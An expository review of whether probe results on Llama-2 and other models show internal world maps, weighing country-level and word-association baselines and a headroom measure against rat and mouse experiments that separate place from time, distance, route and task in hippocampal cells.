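The R² can be very high. Suppose one country has two towns, at 10 and 14 degrees north, and another has two at 50 and 54 degrees north. The probe predicts 12 degrees for the first pair and 52 for the second, so it misses each town by 2 degrees and its squared errors total 16. Guessing the overall average of 32 degrees for every town would give a total of 1,616. R² is therefore 0.99, although the two features contain no information about which country is farther north.

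In *World Properties without World Models*, the psychologist Elan Barenholtz calculated this score for the places that Gurnee and Tegmark used. A predictor that receives each place's true country and returns the average position of that country's training places reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.911. A probe could therefore score this high on a representation that contains only each place's country, even if some of the countries were wrong.

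Gurnee and Tegmark tested this explanation by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe trained without French towns cannot learn a weight for the feature "in France", so a plain list of countries would not help it locate those towns. They ran the same test with US states and the boroughs of New York City. The error is again the share of other predictions that fall closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does, so random guessing gives 0.5.

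| Region left out | Model | Error with the region in training | Error with the region left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| Country | Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| US state | Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| New York borough | Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.262 | 0.433 |

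For countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, so the activations contain more than a list of unrelated countries. For boroughs, the error was close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for left-out countries and states and found the places in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises only how to convert them into degrees.

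They also acknowledged that the test does not rule out a hierarchy of membership features that cross borders, such as "in western Europe" or "in a French-speaking area". A probe could learn roughly where western Europe is from Belgian and Spanish towns and then put French towns there.

Europe accounts for about 29% of the places that Barenholtz sorted by continent. Suppose a probe put a French town at a random spot among its predictions for other European places. About half of those predictions, or about 15% of all predictions, would then be closer to the town's true location than the town's own prediction, which gives an error of about 0.15. By this rough calculation, the errors of 0.16 to 0.17 for left-out countries do not require the model to represent anything finer than continents.

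### Static vectors on the same places

Barenholtz also tested word associations directly by replacing the language model's activations with static word embeddings, keeping the same places, training and test sets, and type of probe. For names with several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors, so no network processed the name. The probe still reached an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, three widely used sets of embeddings.

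To see what such a probe might be detecting, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names at each end of the map. Eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to the American university names "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue" and "madagascar". Place names' similarity to a single word could correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of these words contains a coordinate.

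Word vectors cannot distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz added "entity vectors", one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. An algorithm learns each vector by predicting which words appear around links to the article and which other articles are connected to it. The next table compares entity vectors with word vectors and two language models, Llama-2 and the smaller Pythia, on 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The last column shows how well the predictions order places within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates, then correlated the remainders. Predictions based only on a place's country would score 0.

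| Input to the probe | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² and come within about 0.1 of Llama-2's. They have an advantage because the language models must identify each place from its name alone. The vectors and the set of places also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair competitor to the language models.

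Several results suggest that Llama-2 leads mostly because it puts places in the right country. Its ordering of places within countries is better than that of the other inputs but still weak. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though averaging discards all order within countries. The errors it removed therefore outweighed any real order it discarded.

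Barenholtz then subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything a linear formula could predict from the static vectors. This removed at most a third of the variance but cut the probe's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the embedding. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. Most of what the probe uses is therefore also present in static vectors.

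The language models do better on median error, which is 758 km for Llama-2 and 2,448 km for the static entity vectors. Pythia has about the same R² as the entity vectors but less than half their median error, so R² alone overstates how closely the entity vectors match a language model. This is probably because R² depends on squared errors, so a few of Pythia's predictions that are very wrong can cancel out many accurate ones.

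The gain over static vectors also comes from processing inside the model. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings for the tokens in a name, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The later layers raised it to 0.88.

The best evidence that the vectors encode more than a place's country comes from another of Barenholtz's removals, which subtracted everything that a linear formula could predict from the country labels. R² for the coordinates fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than before. The correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. This is likely because the original probe had used its weights mainly to separate countries, since the differences between countries dominate the squared error.

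An R² near zero is compatible with a correlation of 0.55 within countries, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of that (0.55 squared), or roughly 1% of the total. R² on a world map is therefore barely affected by geography within countries.

Static word vectors explain some of this finer order, but not most of it. When Barenholtz also removed what they could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after a random removal of the same size. So Llama-2 represents something about location within countries that averaged word vectors lack. The model could still be using a longer list, of states and provinces as well as countries, rather than a map. Names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" make this easy because they include the state.

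### Why leaving out a continent gives a different answer

Barenholtz's held-out-region test left out one continent at a time, and the probe did worse than guessing the average location on every input. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors −0.03 and −0.68. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that probes do much better than chance on left-out countries, and both tests included the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The tests differ in what they leave out and how they measure error, so the results may not conflict.

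A left-out country usually has neighbours in the training data, so the probe can place it by its resemblance to them. A left-out continent may lie beyond everything the probe has seen. These are the median errors in longitude for Llama-2 when the probe had no training places from the continent:

| Continent left out | Median error in longitude |
|---|---|
| Africa | 16.9° |
| Europe | 23.6° |
| Asia | 70.3° |
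| Oceania | 147.8° |
| Americas | 152.5° |

Errors are moderate for Africa and Europe, which have other continents to both east and west. The Americas and Oceania lie at the two ends of the longitude scale, where the probe has to extrapolate.

The error measure then magnifies these failures. Barenholtz calculated one R² over all the left-out continents, and the Americas supply about 31% of the places. If the predictions for the Americas all miss by about 152 degrees, they alone add roughly 0.31 × 152², or 7,200, to the average squared error. Even if the longitudes had a standard deviation of 80 degrees, their variance would be only 6,400, so this one continent would push R² below zero. Gurnee and Tegmark's measure depends on how many other predictions lie closer to the true location, not on the distance in degrees. Predicting all of a country's places a thousand kilometres too far east adds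 little error on that measure if few other predictions fall in between.

Failure on a left-out continent does not rule out a map either, because even a perfect map could fail in this way. Suppose a model represented every place as a point on a globe. For places on the equator at longitude θ, two numbers are enough: x = cos θ and y = sin θ. Suppose also that a linear probe has training places only at 0, 75 and 150 degrees east. The following formula fits all three almost exactly:

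longitude = 75 − 75x + 20y

At 40 degrees east, between the training places, the formula gives about 30 degrees, an error of 10. At 90 degrees west, in the Americas, it gives 55 degrees east, an error of 145. The model in this example represents the globe perfectly, but the probe is fairly accurate for a left-out country and misplaces a left-out continent by about as much as Barenholtz found.

A hierarchy of regional features could produce the same pattern, so neither test can distinguish the hierarchy from a globe. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something between the two, in which the model has reference points at several levels of detail and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones.

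Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models, and notes that models larger than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 might generalise better. *World Properties without World Models* recommends test items in which location and vocabulary conflict, such as a place whose described location differs from what its name and associations would suggest. Such items would separate two variables that usually vary together, as changing the rat's speed does in place-cell experiments.

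### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A baseline score is useful only if researchers can say how far above it a probe has to be. Garg proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best R² that simple inputs can reach, and the researcher has to state what those inputs are. The ceiling is the best R² that anyone could reach from everything the model received. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

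U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a U of 1 means it extracts everything available.

Garg predicted the coordinates of the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's study from the spelling of their names alone. The inputs were counts of every run of two to four characters, so "Lyon" yields "ly", "yo", "on", "lyo", "yon" and "lyon". Garg trained several kinds of model on these counts and kept the best, which reached an R² of 0.61 for the world places, slightly more than the 0.59 that Barenholtz obtained with fastText.

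The ceiling is harder to find, because nobody knows how well one could locate a place from its name. Garg set it to 1, the highest possible value, which can only make a positive U smaller. For the largest Llama-2 model, U for world places is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77.

| Places | Floor from spelling | U, Llama-2 7 billion | U, Llama-2 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
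| United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

Probes on the models clearly predict location better than the spelling of names alone for places across the world and the United States, but not measurably better for places in New York City. There, the smaller model's probe scores below the spelling baseline, and the larger model's score of 0.36 is within the baseline's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Many of the city's place names contain a borough or a number that gives away part of the location. Garg notes that the larger model might score better than the smaller one simply because it uses such clues better, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark took its better score as a hint of future city maps.

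A low score can also mean that the input contains little information, as Garg showed on a task with a known floor and ceiling. Small transformers learned to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, and a probe decoded a quantity they needed for this. When Garg changed the data so that the studies revealed less, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in R² was not evidence of a worse internal representation. Something similar could hold down the scores in New York, where a name like "City Hall" might fit many places. A lower ceiling would raise the larger model's U, but it could not lift a score that is indistinguishable from the floor.

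The value of U depends heavily on the choice of floor. With Barenholtz's entity vectors as the floor, at 0.79, Llama-2's average score of about 0.895 on the same places gives a U of 0.5 instead of 0.7. With the true country as the floor, at about 0.965, U would be negative. A high U over Garg's spelling floor shows that Llama-2 has geographical knowledge that the spelling of a name does not supply, but that knowledge could be just a list of which country each place is in, with entries such as "Lyon is in France".

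A good baseline can also strengthen the case for an internal map, as Garg found with Othello-GPT, a transformer that other researchers had trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Moves in Othello can flip the opponent's discs, so a list of moves does not directly show each disc's colour. Garg's baseline used the record of who had placed each disc but ignored the flips, and it classified 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black, white or empty managed only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks flips. But a linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the perspective of the player about to move, reached 99%, compared with 81% for the baseline.

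Garg also applied the method to recordings from a part of the cortex that receives signals about the position and movement of the arm. A device bumped the subject's hand, and the task was to predict the force at the hand afterwards. The floor used only what was measurable before the bump, such as the hand's position, its speed and the force already present, and reached an R² of about 0.1. Decoding brain activity after the bump recovered about 72% of the headroom in one direction and 53% in the other. The ceiling is a less strict limit here than in a language model, where activations depend only on the input, so no probe can beat the best possible prediction from it. A brain also receives signals that the experimenter did not record, so a decoder could in principle score above the measured ceiling.

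## Animal experiments that separate place from sequence and context

A baseline can show that a score has several possible explanations, but not which one is right. To find out, experimenters need conditions in which the explanations predict different firing. Neuroscientists have created such conditions by keeping an animal in one place while the time elapsed or distance run increases, and by bringing it to the same place by a different route or for a different task.

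### Running without going anywhere

If landmarks drive a rat's place cells, then when the rat stops partway through a journey, the cells for that spot should keep firing and the rest should stay quiet. If the hippocampus generates sequences by itself, different cells should continue to fire one after another. *Internally Generated Cell Assembly Sequences in the Rat Hippocampus* (Pastalkova, 2008) tested these predictions with a running wheel.

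Three rats had to alternate between the left and right arms of a figure-eight maze. Between trips through the maze, they ran in a wheel for 10 or 20 seconds, always facing the same way and with their heads almost still. Many hippocampal cells fired briefly at particular points in the wheel run, in much the same order on each trial, and at least one recorded cell was usually active at any moment.

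These fields in time closely resembled place fields. By the same criteria, 32% of the neurons recorded in the wheel had at least one field, compared with 22% in the maze. The median field lasted 0.94 seconds in the wheel and 1.0 seconds in the maze, and peak firing was about 13 spikes per second in both. Many cells fired in both settings, but the order in which they fired in the wheel was unrelated to their order in the maze.

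The rat's location stayed the same throughout a run, so location can't explain when each cell fired. Running doesn't explain it either, because in two control tasks rats ran in the wheel in the same way but had nothing to remember, and most active cells then fired steadily for the whole run.

Location may still affect which cells fire. Different cells fired when rats ran in the wheel in the opposite direction, and Pastalkova took this as a sign that distant cues matter. O'Keefe and Krupic therefore count the experiment among those in which firing depends on place or spatial context. This is compatible with Pastalkova's conclusion, since the surroundings could determine which cells fire and an internal sequence could determine when.

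MacDonald, Lepage and colleagues (2011), in *Hippocampal “time cells” bridge the gap in memory for discontiguous events*, found cells that fired at successive moments in an empty interval between two events. In O'Keefe and Krupic's summary, 73% of the cells depended on both time and place, and 11% on time alone. The cells that depended on time alone are a problem for a purely spatial account, but an experimenter who ignored location would easily have overestimated their number, because most of the cells also depended on place.

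### Time, distance or progress

In 2013 Kraus and colleagues separated time from distance by varying the speed of a motorised treadmill. A cell that fires four seconds into a run fires after 80 centimetres at 20 centimetres per second, and after 160 centimetres at 40 centimetres per second. A cell that fires after 160 centimetres does so at eight seconds at the lower speed and at four seconds at the higher one. The two cells can't be told apart at 40 centimetres per second, so the experiment needs more than one speed.

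Kraus and colleagues ran rats on a treadmill at a randomly chosen speed between 35 and 49 centimetres per second on each run, while a water spout kept the rat's nose in place. A cell that always fired four seconds into a run would therefore fire anywhere from 140 to 196 centimetres along, and a cell that always fired at 160 centimetres would fire after 3.3 to 4.6 seconds. They found some cells that followed time, some that followed distance and some that followed both.

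In some sessions every run lasted a fixed time, and in others every run covered a fixed distance. Abramson and colleagues reanalysed the data to see whether this made a difference. For each cell, they noted when it began to fire on each run and tested which varied less from run to run, the time or the distance. The type of session turned out to matter a great deal:

| Type of session | Cells | Followed distance | Followed time |
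|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 444 | 298 (67%) | 146 (33%) |
| Fixed time | 235 | 76 (32%) | 159 (68%) |

The session type had a significant effect in five of the six rats. Three rats had sessions of only one type, so part of the comparison is between different animals. The method also assigns every cell to time or distance, including cells that follow both. But neither limitation readily explains why the majority switches from distance to time.

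Abramson and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus adapts its code to the task. They also point out that the rat could have used whichever quantity was fixed to judge how close it was to the water at the end of the run. Both majorities could therefore have the same explanation. A cell that fires when the rat is halfway to its water would fire at eight seconds in a 16-second run, whatever the speed, and count as a time cell. In a six-metre run it would fire at three metres, whatever the speed, and count as a distance cell. Varying the speed separates time from distance, but not from progress towards a reward.

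Varying the length of the run can separate progress from elapsed time or distance. In *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state*, Yuan, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) gave five rats delays of both 10 and 30 seconds in the same session. A cell that follows progress and fires three seconds into the short delay should fire nine seconds into the long one. Instead, cells that fired briefly did so at similar times in both. With the treadmill on, 98.5% of them peaked in the first five seconds of the short delay, and 85% did so in the long one. These cells therefore followed the time or distance since the start, not the share of the delay that had passed. Since the rats and the task were different, this doesn't rule out a progress signal in Kraus's recordings.

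Yuan and colleagues also switched the treadmill off for some blocks of trials and let the rats rest. About as many cells had brief time fields during rest as during running (9% to 12% in each condition), so these fields do not require continuous running.

Some cells track time or distance by gradually changing their firing rate, without having a firing field. In *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates*, Heldman, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to run 180 centimetres through a uniformly grey virtual corridor and lick for water near the end. About 9% of cells fired at a particular point in the run. In another 37%, activity jumped as the run began and then declined at a rate that differed from cell to cell. In a further 19%, activity dropped at the start and then rose.

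Such ramps can mark time without any cell being tuned to a particular moment. Suppose two cells start at 10 spikes per second, and one halves its rate every second while the other halves its rate every three seconds. They fire at 1.25 and 5 spikes per second after three seconds, and at about 0.16 and 2.5 after six. The ratio of the two rates gives the elapsed time, and therefore the position on a track crossed at constant speed, even if no cell has a place field.

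The mice ran at very consistent speeds, so Heldman and colleagues could not tell whether the mice themselves tracked time or distance. A statistical model that used the small differences between runs linked about half of the ramping cells to time and about half to distance, with many cells linked to both. When other mice had to wait four seconds without moving, similar shares of cells ramped up and down, so cells can ramp even when the mouse covers no distance. As in Pastalkova's wheel experiment, the firing depended on the task. When water arrived automatically at the end of the corridor, only 0.2% of cells had a field.

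The most extreme case comes from the medial entorhinal cortex, a region outside the hippocampus where grid cells are found. Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, let mice run or rest freely on a wheel in the dark, with their heads held still and no scheduled rewards. In 15 sessions from five mice, cells fired in repeating sequences that lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes. Nearly 94% of the 6,231 cells recorded had a preferred point in the sequence. Another 12 sessions did not show the repeating pattern.

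The sequences did not track the wheel's rotation. Mice completed from 0 to 86 laps during one sequence, or up to about 46 metres, and a sequence could continue while a mouse stood still for as long as 258 seconds. Running made sequences more likely to start, however. Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues think that grid cells probably take part. If so, cells known for their spatial firing can also be part of a pattern that position does not explain. Such a pattern could also produce false spatial correlations. If an animal moved slowly between two parts of a room, a minute-long sequence could line up with its position by chance, much as drifting neurons lined up with action values.

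### The same spot before different turns

Firing sequences can reflect more than elapsed time. Pastalkova's rats had to remember which arm they had just visited, and many cells fired differently in the wheel before left turns than before right turns, especially at the start of the run. Because a rat that has come from the left always goes right on correct trials, this difference could reflect either the last turn or the next one.

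Mistakes show whether a cell's firing reflects where the rat has come from or where it will go next. Suppose a rat has come from the left and wrongly goes left again. A cell that reflects the past should fire as it does before a correct right turn, and a cell that reflects the coming choice should fire as it does before a correct left turn. The firing matched the coming choice. Pastalkova correctly predicted 21 of 25 mistakes from the activity in the wheel, though the sample was small.

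Yuan and colleagues did not find this signal. Their rats chose the correct arm on 85% to 93% of trials, so they remembered the last turn, but only 4.7% to 5.7% of cells distinguished left from right trials during the delay, close to the 5% expected by chance. By the same test, 50% to 60% of cells were turn-selective once the left and right paths had split, so the test was sensitive enough to detect the difference there.

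The sequences also faded after about five seconds, when the brief fields gave way to cells that switched on and stayed active until the delay ended. These cells can indicate that the first few seconds are over, but they give little indication of whether 10 or 25 seconds have passed. Yuan and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference from Pastalkova's results. When they applied Pastalkova's criterion, they found even fewer time cells. Rats with less training had many more time cells (38% to 55%, compared with 15% to 20%), but most of the brief fields still fell in the first few seconds.

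When Yuan and colleagues included the moment when rats entered the delay area, before their heads had settled in one position, the share of turn-selective cells rose above chance for the 10-second delays. Rats arriving from the left and the right may differ slightly in position or heading at that moment, so some of what looks like memory could be ordinary spatial firing. However, Pastalkova found no apparent difference in head position, head direction or speed between left and right trials, so spatial firing does not fully account for the disagreement.

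The same question arises with splitter cells on the stem of a maze. They fire differently at the same spot on left and right trials, but a splitter cell may still fire on only one stretch of the stem. O'Keefe and Krupic therefore class such cells as place cells whose firing rate varies with the destination.

Splitter cells do not appear in every such task. Yuan and colleagues found no more turn-selective cells on the stem than expected by chance, although groups of cells that fired together did distinguish the turns after delays with the treadmill off. Slight differences in the rat's path are also a concern here, because a rat about to turn left may already lean left.

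### Direction and repeated fields

Place cells usually fire more strongly when a rat runs one way along a straight track than the other, but direction matters much less when the rat forages in an open box. The two settings differ in both their shape and the rat's behaviour. In *Leveraging place field repetition to understand positional versus nonpositional inputs*, Hockeimer, Lai and colleagues (2025) combined features of both in a maze laid out like city blocks. Six square obstacles in a 61 by 91 centimetre enclosure left 17 alleys and 12 intersections. Five rats chose their own routes through the maze as they looked for rewards at unpredictable locations.

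In 93 of 310 place fields (30%), firing rates differed significantly with the rat's direction of travel. Direction still mattered for 35% of fields in a model that allowed for changes over time, compared with an average of 15% when the researchers shuffled the direction labels. The effect was therefore not just a result of firing that drifted while the rats changed their habits. Direction can affect firing even when a rat can roam in two dimensions, as long as walls confine it to alleys.

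Some cells in the maze also had fields in several similar locations. A cell might fire in three alleys that all ran north to south, for example. Of 179 cells, only 60 had a single field, and cells with repeated fields had between two and seven. A cell's fields were in alleys of the same orientation more often than expected by chance. A spike from such a cell indicates what kind of location the rat is in, but not which one. Theorists who derive spatial codes from sequence learning count this as support, because similar alleys give a rat similar sequences of experience.

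Even so, a linear decoder recovered the rat's coordinates from the cells as a group, with a median R² of 0.38, well above chance. Repeating cells were about as informative as the others. Several cells that are each ambiguous can together indicate a position, much as a probe can recover a location from language and climate combined.

Repeated fields also let Hockeimer and colleagues compare fields within the same cell. If one signal set both where a cell fired and which direction it preferred, all its fields in north–south alleys should prefer the same direction. But 113 pairs of fields shared a preference and 81 did not. Nearly all of the agreement came from fields along the same straight corridor, where one field's preference explained 24% of the variance in the other's, compared with only 2% for fields in different corridors.

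Firing also became significantly stronger or weaker during the session in about 28% of fields, compared with 5% in shuffled data, and fields of the same cell showed almost no tendency to change together. Hockeimer and colleagues conclude that one set of inputs determines where a cell fires, while others adjust how strongly it fires in each field. The previous and next turns had no clear effect in this maze, possibly because the unpredictable rewards gave the rats little reason to remember a turn or plan the next one.

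### When the surroundings or the task change

Remapping experiments also test the effect of context. The experimenter changes the room, the cues or the task and records the same cells again. A cell's field can move or disappear. It can also stay in place while the cell fires more or less strongly there, which neuroscientists call "rate remapping".

O'Keefe and Krupic describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the effect of visual cues on cells depended on the surroundings. The researchers gave silent cells artificial place fields by making them fire at a chosen point on a virtual track. When the researchers then moved nearby visual cues along the track, the new fields followed. The same cues had no effect on the cells on a virtual track of a different shape.

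Time cells can remap too. In *Hippocampal time cell dynamics evolve with learning to reflect cognitive demands*, Bigus, Bowler and colleagues (2025) trained mice, with their heads held still in the dark, on pairs of puffs of the same odour. Each puff lasted two or five seconds, with a three-second gap between them. Early in training the mice saw only long–short and short–long pairs, and had to learn to lick after the second puff. By the end of this phase, the same cells tended to fire at corresponding moments in both kinds of trial, such as the start of the second puff. Those moments came at different times after the trial began, so the cells were following the stage of the task more than elapsed time.

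Bigus and colleagues then added pairs of two short puffs, after which licking brought no reward, so the mice now had to attend to duration. The long–short and short–long trials were unchanged, but firing in the two was less similar than before. It now diverged soon after the puffs began to differ, and many cells lost their field in one kind of trial. Location and stimuli stayed the same in these trials, so neither explains the change. But the mice had also had more training by then, and their number rose from four to seven between recordings, so the need to attend to duration may not be the only cause.

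### Sounds, smells and the case for place

The wheel keeps location constant while other things vary. O'Keefe and Krupic base their defence of the cognitive map on the reverse design, which keeps the stimulus constant and changes the location.

Itskov and colleagues taught rats to respond to four sounds on two platforms in different parts of a laboratory. Two of the sounds meant "turn left" and the other two "turn right". About 21% of hippocampal cells responded to at least one sound on at least one platform. Of these cells, 87% responded in only one of the four combinations of platform and turn, and none responded in more than two. In a similar experiment with textures, 86% of cells distinguished the textures on only one platform. Another group injected fluids of different tastes into rats' mouths as they foraged. Of the place cells, 15% responded to taste, but only when the rat received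 the fluid inside the cell's place field.

The pattern has exceptions. In a study by Wood and colleagues, 10 of 127 cells responded to odour but to nothing else the researchers varied. O'Keefe and Krupic also list a study by Sun and colleagues in which cells signalled which lap the animal was on, independently of their place fields. The claim that responses "almost invariably" depend on location allows for a few such cases, but these cases make it hard to argue that every hippocampal response is spatial.

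The platform experiments also vary more than location. Itskov's platforms faced in opposite directions, so a rat that moved between them had a new view and heading as well as a new position. A change in firing between the platforms shows that the response is not to the sound alone, but the change could be due to location or context. In their survey, O'Keefe and Krupic group dependence on place, goal location and spatial context into one category. That is reasonable for asking whether space matters at all, but too broad for deciding what a particular place field means.

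Shan, Lubenov and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Spatial tuning and brain state account for dorsal hippocampal CA1 activity* (2016). They used a task that requires the hippocampus but has nothing to do with location. A tone sounds, and after a short gap a mild electrical pulse makes the rat blink. With practice, the rat begins to blink before the pulse. Earlier studies had found hippocampal cells that seemed to respond to the tone, but had not mapped those cells' place fields. Shan and colleagues sounded the tone at random locations while three rats ran back and forth on a track.

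Shan and colleagues recorded 1,264 cells. The overall results resembled those of the earlier studies, since 10% of cells changed their firing significantly after the tone, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But no cell responded on even half of the trials. One of the clearest examples would have responded on 76% of trials if its average response had been typical, but it responded on only 32%. Sorting the trials by location explained this inconsistency, because cells fired more after the tone if the rat was inside their place field and fell silent if it was outside.

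The cells responded to the tone only when the rats were sitting, although the rats learned the blink just as well on running trials. If the tone strengthened place firing, the response should have been strongest during running, when place cells are most active. At rest, the hippocampus produces short bursts called ripples, in which cells can fire even though the rat is far from their place fields. The tone roused the rat, which stopped the ripples, and the apparent response to the sound was the cells going back to firing according to location.

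Shan and colleagues conclude that all the cells were place cells. For 484 of them, they infer this from a lack of firing, since these cells hardly fired on the track and may simply have had no field there. The fields that did appear also depended on the direction of running, so the firing was spatial but did not depend only on location. The experiment tested responses to a tone, not firing during a delay, so it does not explain the sequences in Pastalkova's wheel. It does illustrate that a code can look non-spatial when experimenters do not measure location, as well as spatial when they vary nothing else.

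### What each design can separate

The designs differ in how much they leave unresolved:

| Design | What it separates | What can still vary together |
|---|---|---|
| Running in place at a steady speed | current location from sequence | time, distance and number of steps |
| Running in place at several speeds | time from distance | the fixed quantity and progress to the reward |
| Delays of two lengths | time since the start from progress to the end | time and distance, if the speed is constant |
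| One spot, different routes | current location from route | past and coming turns, except after mistakes |
| One stimulus on two platforms | the stimulus from its setting | location, heading and view |
| One stimulus at random points on a track | the stimulus from location | location and direction, unless analysed separately |

In these designs the experimenter controls at least one of the variables. In Heldman's corridor and Hockeimer's maze, the animals' own behavior mostly determined how time, distance, direction and location varied together, and the researchers used statistics to separate them afterwards. That is enough to show that cells mix several kinds of information. But if a mouse always runs at nearly the same speed, time and distance are hard to tell apart, and how much of the firing the statistical model attributes to each may depend on its assumptions. Probes for the coordinates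 of real cities have the same weakness, because researchers cannot move Lyon to Japan and leave the rest of its description unchanged. They have to separate its location from its country and vocabulary by calculation.

Even an experiment that cleanly separates the variables does not sort cells into permanent types. Many of the cells that followed time or distance on Kraus's treadmill had place fields elsewhere in the maze. Knierim offers an explanation in *Path integration and representations of space–time in the hippocampus*. Models of path integration, which is keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, extend easily to distance and time, so one mechanism could produce a place cell in one task and a time cell in another. Evidence that a cell follows one variable, such as time on a treadmill, is therefore not automatically evidence that it ignores another, such as place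 in the maze.

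## Theories in which sequences or word co-occurrence produce map-like codes

The animal experiments show that hippocampal cells can follow time, distance or the task as well as location, but they do not explain why the same cells do all of this. In one theory, the hippocampus learns only sequences, and place fields are a by-product. Another theory derives language models' map-like codes for places from how often words occur near each other. In both cases, an observer can read coordinates from the learned code even though the system never receives any.

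### Splitting and merging what looks the same

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that animals cannot sense their coordinates. A rat sees, touches and smells its surroundings, but many places look alike. It can tell one stretch of grey wall from another only by what came before and what comes after.

Their model, the clone-structured graph, comes from an earlier paper, *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021). The model gives each observation several hidden copies, or clones. Every clone of "grey wall" responds to a grey wall, but each has its own links to clones of other observations.

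Suppose an animal experiences three sequences equally often: A-D-E, B-D-E and C-D-F. A model that considers only the current observation learns that D leads to E two-thirds of the time and to F one-third of the time. It makes the same prediction when D follows C, even though F is then certain. Two copies of D solve the problem, one that follows A or B and leads to E, and another that follows C and leads to F.

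A model could also store "D after A", "D after B" and "D after C" as separate states, one for each history. The clone-structured graph merges the first two because they have the same future, and this merging allows it to represent places. A rat can reach the middle of a room by many routes, and a learner with a separate state for each route would have no single state for the middle. If the same experiences can follow every route, one copy can represent it for all of them.

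The researchers choose the number of copies in advance. A standard procedure called expectation-maximisation then alternates between two steps. It estimates which copy was active at each moment, given the current links, and then adjusts the links to match how often one copy followed another after each action. In the trained model, the activity r of copy j changes at every step:

rⱼ(now) ∝ mⱼ × Σ rᵢ(before) × T(i → j, action)

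Here mⱼ is 1 if copy j belongs to the current observation and 0 otherwise, T is the strength of the link from copy i to copy j for the action just taken, and the sum runs over all copies. The activities add up to 1, so each is the probability that the animal is in that state. If an animal starts at D with no history, the two copies of D share the activity. Once the animal observes F, the model can infer that the second copy of D was the correct one.

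George and colleagues tested the model on a simulated animal that took 50,000 random steps through a room. The room had 48 locations but only four colours, so the current colour gave little information about location. The learned links nevertheless reproduced the room's layout. The model received the animal's actions as labels, without being told which one meant "north". Even without the actions, it recovered part of the layout. Large empty rooms were harder to learn. The model learned an empty room of 6 by 8 squares, but in a 9 by 11 room it could not distinguish a few locations in the middle.

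### How a hidden copy gets a place field

Raju and colleagues find a copy's place field much as an experimenter does for a cell in a rat, by averaging the copy's activity at each of the agent's true locations. Many copies have neat place fields. But the true locations come from the simulation, and the agent neither has access to them nor needs them. To return to a remembered spot, it looks for a chain of actions that links the copy active now to the copy that was active there.

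Plotting activity on a floor plan discards the order of events, and Raju and colleagues suspect that this is a source of many apparent anomalies in place cells. For example, suppose a corridor has nine squares and is blank except at its end walls, and one copy has come to represent the fourth square. An agent reaches that square three steps after leaving the left end, or five steps after leaving the right end. If an experimenter stretches the corridor to 13 squares, an agent walking right still activates the copy at square 4, but an agent walking left activates it at square 8. On a plot that combines both directions, the cell seems to have gained a second field.

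In 1996, O'Keefe and Burgess reported that when they elongated a rat's box, some place fields split into two peaks. The cell fired at each peak mainly when the rat was moving away from the wall that peak was tied to. Other researchers explained the split by proposing that cells encode distances to walls. Raju and colleagues object that a purely geometric explanation doesn't predict the effect of direction, whereas a sequence model does.

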